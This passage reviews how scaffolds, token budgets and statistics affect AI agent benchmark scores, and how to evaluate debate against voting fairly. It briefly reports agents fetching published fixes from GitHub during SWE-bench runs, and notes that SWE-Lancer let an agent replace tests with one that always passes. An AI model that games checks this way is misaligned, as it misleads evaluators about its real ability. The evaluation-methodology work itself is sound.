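| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

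The DeepSeek results show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the gap would have been significant in a standard test on that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is larger, and the likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. That is about 7% of the tasks, close to the full deficit of eight or nine points, although the model would probably have failed some of them anyway. A higher limit raised the number of successful attempts on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation but is not conclusive.

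With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. Liu and Han found that some combinations of model and scaffold produce gaps as large as those Epoch AI reports, but that no scaffold was consistently better across models. Most differences on the larger set of tasks were within five points.

Liu and Han calculate that, with one run per scaffold on about 445 tasks, a test would detect a five-point difference 80% of the time. Many advertised gains are smaller. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has promoted its own coding scaffold with a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code. Detecting a gain of that size as reliably would take several runs per scaffold or many more tasks.

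Web access can make a much bigger difference. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the fixes are online. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. On a leaderboard that permits web access, a scaffold could gain points by making it easier to look up the answer.

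The adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, can matter just as much. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A low leaderboard score may therefore be due more to a minimal adapter than to a bad scaffold or a weak model.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Coding agents mostly read files, edit them and run tests, so a strong model may need little help from the scaffold. GAIA's questions are more varied. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three scaffolds with three attempts per question:

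- ReAct is the single-agent baseline.
- Planner-Actor-Rater is a multi-agent design in which a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-Executor writes a plan first and then gives it to the same model in a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 86 questions at GAIA's middle difficulty level. A technical fault cut short some attempts with Claude models. The main figures count unfinished attempts as wrong. Where leaving them out changes the score by more than a point, the score without them is given in parentheses.

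| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (52.9) | 22.5 (25.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (75.5) | 59.7 (72.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (84.9) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The scaffold affects which model comes first. GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, 21 points ahead of Opus, but Gemini leads with Planner-then-Executor. With Planner-Actor-Rater, GPT-5.5 leads if unfinished attempts count as wrong, but Opus is seven points ahead of it if they don't.

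Starace highlights a 28-point gap for Opus between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, after excluding attempts affected by the fault. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two. The fault tended to occur after the software had removed old web addresses from a long history. Long histories are more likely on hard questions, so excluding those attempts would inflate the multi-agent score.

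The tools also differed, with ReAct having a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had web search and an editor. Opus's gain over ReAct could therefore come partly from better-suited tools, as Starace acknowledges. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Opus and Sonnet scored only two to four points higher with the multi-agent design, but Haiku scored at least 20 points higher and Gemini 11 points lower.

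This weakens one of Starace's conclusions. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, then rejected the prediction largely because Opus's gap at this level was as wide as Haiku's. But when the tools are the same, Haiku's gap is far wider than Sonnet's or Opus's, which fits both the prediction and Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. Gemini is an exception, so the question remains open. All five models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the results might differ with it on.

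### Similar scores at different costs

Even when two scaffolds achieve similar accuracy, one may use far more tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They divided the total tokens, including those used on failed tasks, by the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
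|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight points between scaffolds, and the statistical uncertainty was about as large as that gap. Another table in the paper lists 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax and 22 for OpenCode, which would make the largest gap ten points. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

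That factor of 40 may be mostly an accounting error. With Qwen, Goose's count comes to about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or little more than 700 per turn. This is hard to believe, since every turn normally resends the history and the instructions, which included guidance on four skills. OpenCode's count comes to about 26,000 per turn, which is much more plausible. Goose reports only a total, and if that covers just the final model call or leaves out repeated text, its real use was far higher. Vats and Golev mention accounting as one possible cause but still treat the ratio as robust. OpenHands and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, differed by less than a factor of two.

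A scaffold that uses 40 times as many tokens may cost less than 40 times as much, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. Liu and Han therefore priced new input, repeated input and output separately. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the most expensive scaffold cost only 3% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36 yuan, but Claude Code was not detectably more accurate.

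The scaffold with the shortest prompt did not always use the fewest tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and its growing history made it use the most tokens.

A new benchmark record may reflect higher spending as well as a better model, and using a team of agents is one way to spend more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Yet the price of running the leading models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They recommend that evaluators publish the cost of each benchmark run.

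Token limits give a rough idea of the cost. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models cost $8 per million input tokens, so reading 10 million tokens for one BrowseComp question would cost $80 before any discount for repeated text. Few questions are likely to need that many tokens, but a user with a budget of one dollar per question shouldn't expect to match the published score.

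### When a custom scaffold is justified

Companies have good reason to use their own scaffolds, because a poor scaffold can hide what a model can do. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2% with more. The higher score is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all.

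A standard scaffold may also favour some models over others. Developers can train a model on records of agents working in one scaffold, so that it learns that scaffold's tools and message formats. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when run in a different scaffold.

Customers also buy complete systems. *CursorBench* tests models inside Cursor, a commercial code editor. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% there at $8.23 per task, and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Cursor customers can see from these figures that Fable 5 costs more than twice as much per task for an extra half point. Multi-agent scores can be useful for the same reason. Opus 4.8 launched alongside subagents that work in parallel, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, so its users could run teams of agents too.

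This defence works when the score is for a system that customers can use at a cost they would accept. It doesn't apply to the 93.6% for Opus 5, which depended on an unreleased setting. The orchestrator's 88.5% fairly measures how well Opus 4.8 can search when cost doesn't matter. But it can't show that Opus 4.8 is a better model than GPT-5.5, whose score may come from one agent with a fixed budget.

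A comparison of custom scaffolds can also be unfair if more work went into the scaffolds for some models than for others. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others, according to Starace. METR treats its results as lower bounds, which is reasonable for each model separately, but a difference between two lower bounds could partly reflect how much work went into each scaffold. Epoch AI warns that tailoring a scaffold to each model can turn into tuning it for the benchmark.

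Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for testing what is possible at the frontier. In coding, the two approaches may produce similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, its developer's own product, and 37 in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the other three. For models like these, a company could publish a standard-scaffold score next to its custom one without making its model look much worse.

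## What would a fair evaluation require?

People use multi-agent scores to compare models, orchestration designs, and complete systems, and each comparison needs its own experiment.

| Question | What stays fixed | What varies | What a higher score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Scaffold, limits and test setup | The model | This model does better in this scaffold |
| Which orchestration design is better? | Model, framework, tools, token budget and test setup | The design | This design does better with this model and budget |
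| Which complete system is better? | Questions, scoring, rules on outside help, and a limit on cost or time | Everything else | This system is the better choice for these tasks at this price |

Suppose a debate among GPT-5.5 agents in LangGraph outscores a single Claude agent in Claude Code. If both cost about the same, a customer could reasonably choose the debate. But the two systems differ in model, design and software, so the result can't show which of these caused the higher score.

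Even a well-controlled result may not hold for other frameworks or models. A model that leads in one framework may simply suit that framework. If it leads in three very different frameworks, it is probably better at the task. A design can also win with one model and lose with another, as Jarvis did on GAIA in BenchAgent.

### A protocol for testing debate

Researchers testing whether debate improves answers to grade-school arithmetic problems should compare it with two baselines. One is a strong single agent that has the same model and tools, reasons step by step, and may use as many tokens as the debate. The other is self-consistency with the same total number of tokens. A debate that uses 8,100 tokens per question, like the earlier example with three agents and three rounds, would be compared with a vote over 27 independent answers. Methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ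 in number of calls and price, so the researchers should report those too.

*Multi Agent*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to building agent teams in its evaluation software, Inspect, warns that these teams often do no better than a simple agent that reasons and calls tools in a loop. It recommends building the simple agent first, so that developers can measure whether each addition helps.

No system should get feedback from the scorer on whether its answer was right. In one example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, an agent has three attempts and can try again if its first submission is wrong. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 60% of the time would score 93.6% this way, while a majority vote over three of its answers would score 64.8%. Retrying makes sense when users can check an answer themselves, for example by testing a password. On arithmetic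 problems, every system should get one scored attempt.

The researchers should run every model in every framework. With three models and three frameworks, that gives nine pairings, and in each one they should measure debate's score minus the vote's. If debate scores higher in all nine, the gain is unlikely to depend on one library. If it scores higher in LangGraph but lower in CrewAI, they should look for a fault in one of the two versions before drawing conclusions about debate.

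This is practical for short questions. Testing three methods in each of nine pairings, with 1,300 questions and three runs, takes 105,300 attempts, or about 0.85 billion tokens at 8,100 tokens per attempt. GAIA has only 165 validation tasks, but BenchAgent's single agent used about 460,000 tokens on each, so the same plan would take roughly six billion tokens. Researchers who don't have the budget for this could test fewer frameworks and limit their claims to those.

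A fair evaluation gives all systems the same questions, tools and limits. The same limit can still favour one model over another, because some models describe a plan in one turn and act on it in the next. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends having a capable model attempt the task first, to check that the limit is high enough to complete it.

Testing at only one token limit may also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute found that the cost per success on difficult security challenges first fell and then rose as the token budget grew. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the rate of progress the institute measured on cyber tasks was about 60% higher with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. How a team compares with a single agent could also depend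 on the budget, so it is better to report results for both at several budgets.

Live web search makes it harder to keep test conditions the same. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a question that required it to name China's richest billionaire in April 2025. It correctly answered Zhang Yiming when using saved web pages, but with live search, an outdated summary led it to answer Zhong Shanshan. The model, prompts, tools and step limit were identical. This was one of three cases chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but using saved pages would avoid them.

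The model can change during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, could by default serve the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the provider and model version. They should also alternate between debate and baseline runs, so that any remaining change affects both.

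Every system also needs the same answer extractor. Before using it, people should check a sample of outputs from each system without knowing which system produced them. If they find no errors in 300 outputs, the error rate is probably below 1%. If a model grades the answers, it should also be the same for every system. In Inspect's standard model-based scorer for factual answers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user chooses another grader, so two models compared with that default would have different graders.

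Besides wrong answers, evaluations should report crashes and timeouts, each as a separate category. Inspect treats the two differently by default. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, a question that reaches a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". According to the institute's *Handling Errors*, a question that fails with an error gets no score, and one example there allows errors on up to 10% of questions. Suppose a debate gets 850 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong, and crashes on the other 100. Its accuracy is 85.0% if the crashes count as wrong and 94.4% if they are excluded.

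A framework can earn points when it crashes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because those tasks were deliberately impossible and the scorer only checked that the agent had left the database unchanged. The idle agent outscored one that used GPT-4o. A framework that crashed on every task could get the same 38% if the evaluation program scored its empty output.

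A fair evaluation should report cost alongside accuracy. *CORE-Agent*, a results page from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists 24 model configurations run in the same scaffold on a test of reproducing scientific papers. Judging by the percentages, the test has 45 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost of the run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | $412.42 | $17.93 |
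| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 20 | $92.34 | $4.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9 | $12.55 | $1.39 |

Opus 4.1 leads Sonnet 4.5 by three tasks but costs more than four times as much to run. It also leads the newer Opus 4.5 by four tasks. With so few tasks, either lead could easily be due to chance.

Finally, researchers should publish their code, software versions and complete logs. For a debate, the logs should include each agent's messages and vote, the aggregator's output and the extracted answer. Without all of these, readers can't tell whether the agents talked each other out of a correct answer or the software lost it afterwards.

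Checking the logs can also uncover faults that don't show up in scores. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent from τ-bench's official repository before an automated search of their logs showed that the agent's worked examples came from the test questions. They discarded the results.

### How many questions and runs?

A system that answers 85% of 400 questions correctly has a standard error of

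√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/400) = 0.018,

or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 81.5% to 88.5%. This treats the 400 questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. The interval describes how well the system would do on similar questions, which is usually what readers want to know.

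Comparing two systems takes more questions than many people expect. Suppose debate answers 88% of questions correctly, a vote answers 85% correctly, and the two disagree on 15%.

| | Vote right | Vote wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 79% | 9% | 88% |
| Debate wrong | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

Debate gains a point on 9% of the questions, loses a point on 6%, and ties on the rest. If D is the share of questions on which the systems disagree and δ is the difference in accuracy, the variance of the difference on one question is D − δ². The number of questions needed is

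n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²)/δ² = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.03²)/0.03² ≈ 1,300.

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a true three-point difference 80% of the time. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so it is barely large enough.

If each system answered a different random set of questions, each would need about 2,030. Pairing saves more than a third because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of that shared effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. In symbols,

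Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two systems' scores on a question. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when they tend to succeed on the same questions. Here the variance falls from 0.233 to 0.149.

The 15% disagreement rate is an assumption, and a small pilot would give a better estimate. The test would need about 430 questions if the systems disagreed on only 5% of them, and about 2,600 if they disagreed on 30%.

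*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired results that are either right or wrong. It uses only the questions on which the systems disagree. With 400 questions and the percentages above, debate alone would be right on 36 and the vote alone on 24, so

z = (36 − 24)/√(36 + 24) = 1.55,

which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. A test with 400 questions would detect this three-point difference only about a third of the time. To have 80% power, the difference would have to be about 5.4 points.

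Repeated runs help, but they can't replace more questions. Miller's general formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B))/δ².

Here σ² is the average variance between one system's runs on the same question, and K is its number of runs. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from question to question, and more runs can't reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

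Three runs on 400 questions don't amount to 1,200 independent questions. Evaluators usually account for this by averaging each question's results across runs before calculating the standard error. Questions that share a source aren't fully independent either. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

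Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to avoid this noise. In another of Miller's examples, it raises a model's expected accuracy on true-or-false questions from 67% to 75%, so the test no longer measures the model as people use it. It would also remove most of the benefit of voting, because the answers would be nearly identical.

Testing many systems increases the risk of false positives. Six designs on ten benchmarks give 60 comparisons with the baseline. If no design had any effect, about three would still look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) corrected for this in a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main comparison before they see any results. They can also check their analysis by using it to compare two runs of the same system.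 If it often shows a difference there, it can't be trusted when it shows one between debate and voting.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the largest effort so far to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their software can run any agent that accepts a task and returns an answer through a small Python function, and it records every model call and its cost. Before this project, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold.

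The ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also reversed between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. In the SeeAct scaffold, GPT-5 scored 42% and Sonnet 4 scored 37%. In Browser-Use, GPT-5 scored 32% and Sonnet 4 scored 40%. Sonnet 4 cost $246 to run in SeeAct and $1,577 in Browser-Use, about six times as much for a gain of three points. Kapoor and colleagues highlight a ninefold cost difference, but that compares GPT-5 in one scaffold with Sonnet 4 in the other, so it reflects a change of model as well as scaffold.

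Higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which suggests that more computation does not always help. Some of the 21 may be due to chance, because most results come from a single run. Repeated runs were too expensive, with some benchmarks costing thousands of dollars per model.

A fair evaluation also needs to record technical failures separately from wrong answers. Logs from three benchmarks show that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how many of these tasks the agents would otherwise have solved. They also warn that an agent may hit a provider's rate limit without reporting it, so the software records a wrong answer.

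The main gap for multi-agent research is that the main comparison includes no scaffold for debate or for voting over independent answers, so the leaderboard can't show whether either is worth its cost. The software could run both, and its cost records would make it easier to match their budgets.

### A unified framework, Inspect and a checklist

Zhu, Sun and colleagues want researchers to compare models in one shared framework. Each benchmark would supply its tasks, tools and environment, while the framework would fix the prompts around the task, the memory, the handling of tool calls and the control loop. Every score would carry a version number, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. The idea comes from MLPerf, a set of tests for computer hardware and software.

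The proposal distinguishes between testing a model and testing a finished product, and argues that companies should remain free to improve their products' scaffolds. Testing an orchestration design falls between these two aims. Debate is part of the scaffold, so an evaluation that fixed the whole scaffold could not compare debate with voting. The proposal calls for reports on communication between agents, but it gives no rule for choosing the number of agents or matching their token use.

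Zhu, Sun and colleagues also expect scores from custom scaffolds to remain comparable if the scaffolds follow the same rules for model calls, tools and memory. MASEval gives reason to doubt this, since one model's score varied by 30 points between frameworks even with the same agents, tools and step limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues report no benchmark scores from their proposed framework, so it is still unclear whether it would solve the problem.

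Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, already provides much of the software needed for a fair evaluation. It includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and users can build teams of agents or run outside products such as Claude Code. An earlier version of its documentation describes a way to connect agents built with AutoGen or LangChain. Inspect can limit messages, tokens, time and cost, and it calculates standard errors.

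To make the comparison fair, users still have to choose the baselines, match the budgets and decide how to treat failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* helps by giving missing answers, wrong answers and malfunctions different labels. Users should also record the version of Inspect, because updates can affect how it handles failures. For example, a recent entry in the institute's changelog describes a fix for a fault in which a group of errors could hide a serious tool failure or a limit.

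The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, is for people who build or use benchmarks. Its task items cover matters such as rate limits, leftover files and access to the answers. Its scoring items call for stated answer formats and evidence that a model judge's scores agree with human scores. It also calls for statistical significance and suitable baselines in published results.

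Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passed and score 100% without doing the work. Among OSWorld's Chrome browser tasks, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 and lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

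Fixing these faults in the benchmark would make comparisons of single agents and teams more reliable. But a benchmark could meet every item on the checklist and still be used for an unfair test of debate, because the checklist doesn't require equal token use, results from several frameworks or a record of messages between agents.

| Requirement | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Unified framework | Inspect | Checklist |
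|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold for every model | Mostly, with some combinations missing | Required | Possible | Not covered |
| Single-agent and voting baselines at equal tokens | No | Not specified | Left to the user | Baselines, but no token rule |
| Several frameworks | Two scaffolds on some benchmarks | No, one shared scaffold | Possible | Not covered |
| Failures separate from wrong answers | Partly, through log analysis | Shared failure categories | Separate labels, but limits usually count as wrong | Stop the test if a service fails |
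| Repeated runs and error bars | Mostly single runs | Not specified | Supported | Statistical significance |
| Cost beside accuracy | Yes | Required | Cost limits available | Not covered |
| Logs and versions | All logs public | Versioned rules | Detailed logs | Open code and stated tool versions |

None of these efforts includes the most important comparison for debate, which is against a vote that uses the same number of tokens. Inspect or the leaderboard's software could already run it.

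### When a common scaffold favours one model

The main objection to a fixed scaffold is that it may suit some models better than others. Zhu, Sun and colleagues raise this problem with commercial products. They argue that if researchers ran a competitor's model in Claude Code, the result would partly measure how well that model worked with software made for Claude. They recommend a neutral scaffold and suggest smolagents as the reference version.

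But a general-purpose scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. Kapoor and colleagues compared the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, which uses smolagents, with SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Generalist scaffold | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 54% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 12% | 46% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 0% | 46% |

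Opus 4.1 leads o4-mini by 36 points in the generalist scaffold, but they tie in SWE-Agent. Fifty tasks are too few for a precise ranking, but chance is very unlikely to explain a change this large. It is also hard to believe that o3 can't fix any of the bugs, since it fixed 23 in SWE-Agent. If the test had used only the generalist scaffold, the results would have suggested a huge difference in coding ability, when most of the gap came from how well each model worked with that scaffold.

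For each model, researchers can publish a fixed-scaffold score and a best-effort score from a scaffold that suits the model. In the generalist scaffold, Opus 4.1 scores 42% and o4-mini scores 6%, but both score 54% in SWE-Agent, the better of the two scaffolds for each model. A developer who must use the generalist scaffold should therefore choose Opus 4.1, but these scores don't justify paying more for Opus 4.1 if the developer can use SWE-Agent.

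For the best-effort score, each model should get the same engineering time and token budget for tuning, so that uneven tuning doesn't decide the result. The engineers should tune on separate practice questions and settle on a scaffold before they see the test questions. If they instead tried three scaffolds that are each 85% accurate on 400 test questions and kept the highest score, chance alone would add about 1.5 points, assuming independent errors.

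Giving engineers equal time to adapt the software to each model doesn't guarantee that they will do it equally well, since they may know one model better. The weakness of the fixed-scaffold score is that nobody adapts the software to any model. If both scores favour the same model, readers can be fairly confident in the ranking. If the scores favour different models, testing with more fixed scaffolds would show whether the first one was unusual.

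A prompt written for a single agent may work poorly for an agent in a debate, so identical wording could put debate at a disadvantage. Researchers could report one comparison with shared prompts and another in which debate, voting and the single agent each get the same amount of tuning.

### A disclosure for one debate run

The example below is an imaginary run of Microsoft's debate tutorial on GSM8K. It follows the tutorial's design but fixes the round counter and the way ties are handled. The results are invented, and the intervals come from paired comparisons.

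| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | Does debate beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens? |
| Model | GPT-4o mini, version of 18 July 2024, called directly through OpenAI; temperature 1.0 |
| Framework | AutoGen 0.4.0; code and all prompts published |
| Design | Four solvers in a ring; three rounds, including the independent answers; majority vote; random choice after a tie; new solvers for each question |
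| Baselines | Vote over 36 independent answers; single agent that answers and then checks its work, with the same token cap as the debate |
| Questions | All 1,319 in the GSM8K test set; prompts tuned on 200 training questions |
| Tools and limits | No tools; 1,024 output tokens per call; two minutes per question; up to three retries after a rate-limit error |
| Answer extraction | Same rule for all systems; people checked 300 outputs from each and found no errors |
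| Debate outcomes | 1,226 right, 85 wrong, 5 unreadable, 3 timed out |
| Debate accuracy | 92.9% with timeouts counted as wrong; 93.2% without them |
| Vote accuracy | 93.7%; debate minus vote is −0.8 points (95% interval, −2.1 to +0.6) |
| Single-agent accuracy | 90.9%; debate minus single agent is +2.0 points (95% interval, +0.5 to +3.6) |
| Other debate runs | 93.3% and 92.6% |
| Tokens per question | Debate: 9,000 input and 1,800 output; vote: 5,400 input and 5,400 output; single agent: 1,000 input and 400 output |
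| Cost per 1,000 questions | Debate $2.43, vote $4.05, single agent $0.39, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens |
| Logs | Every prompt, reply, retry, vote and extracted answer, with dates and software versions |
| Supported conclusion | With this model and setup, debate beat the single agent, but there was no sign that it beat a vote with the same number of tokens |
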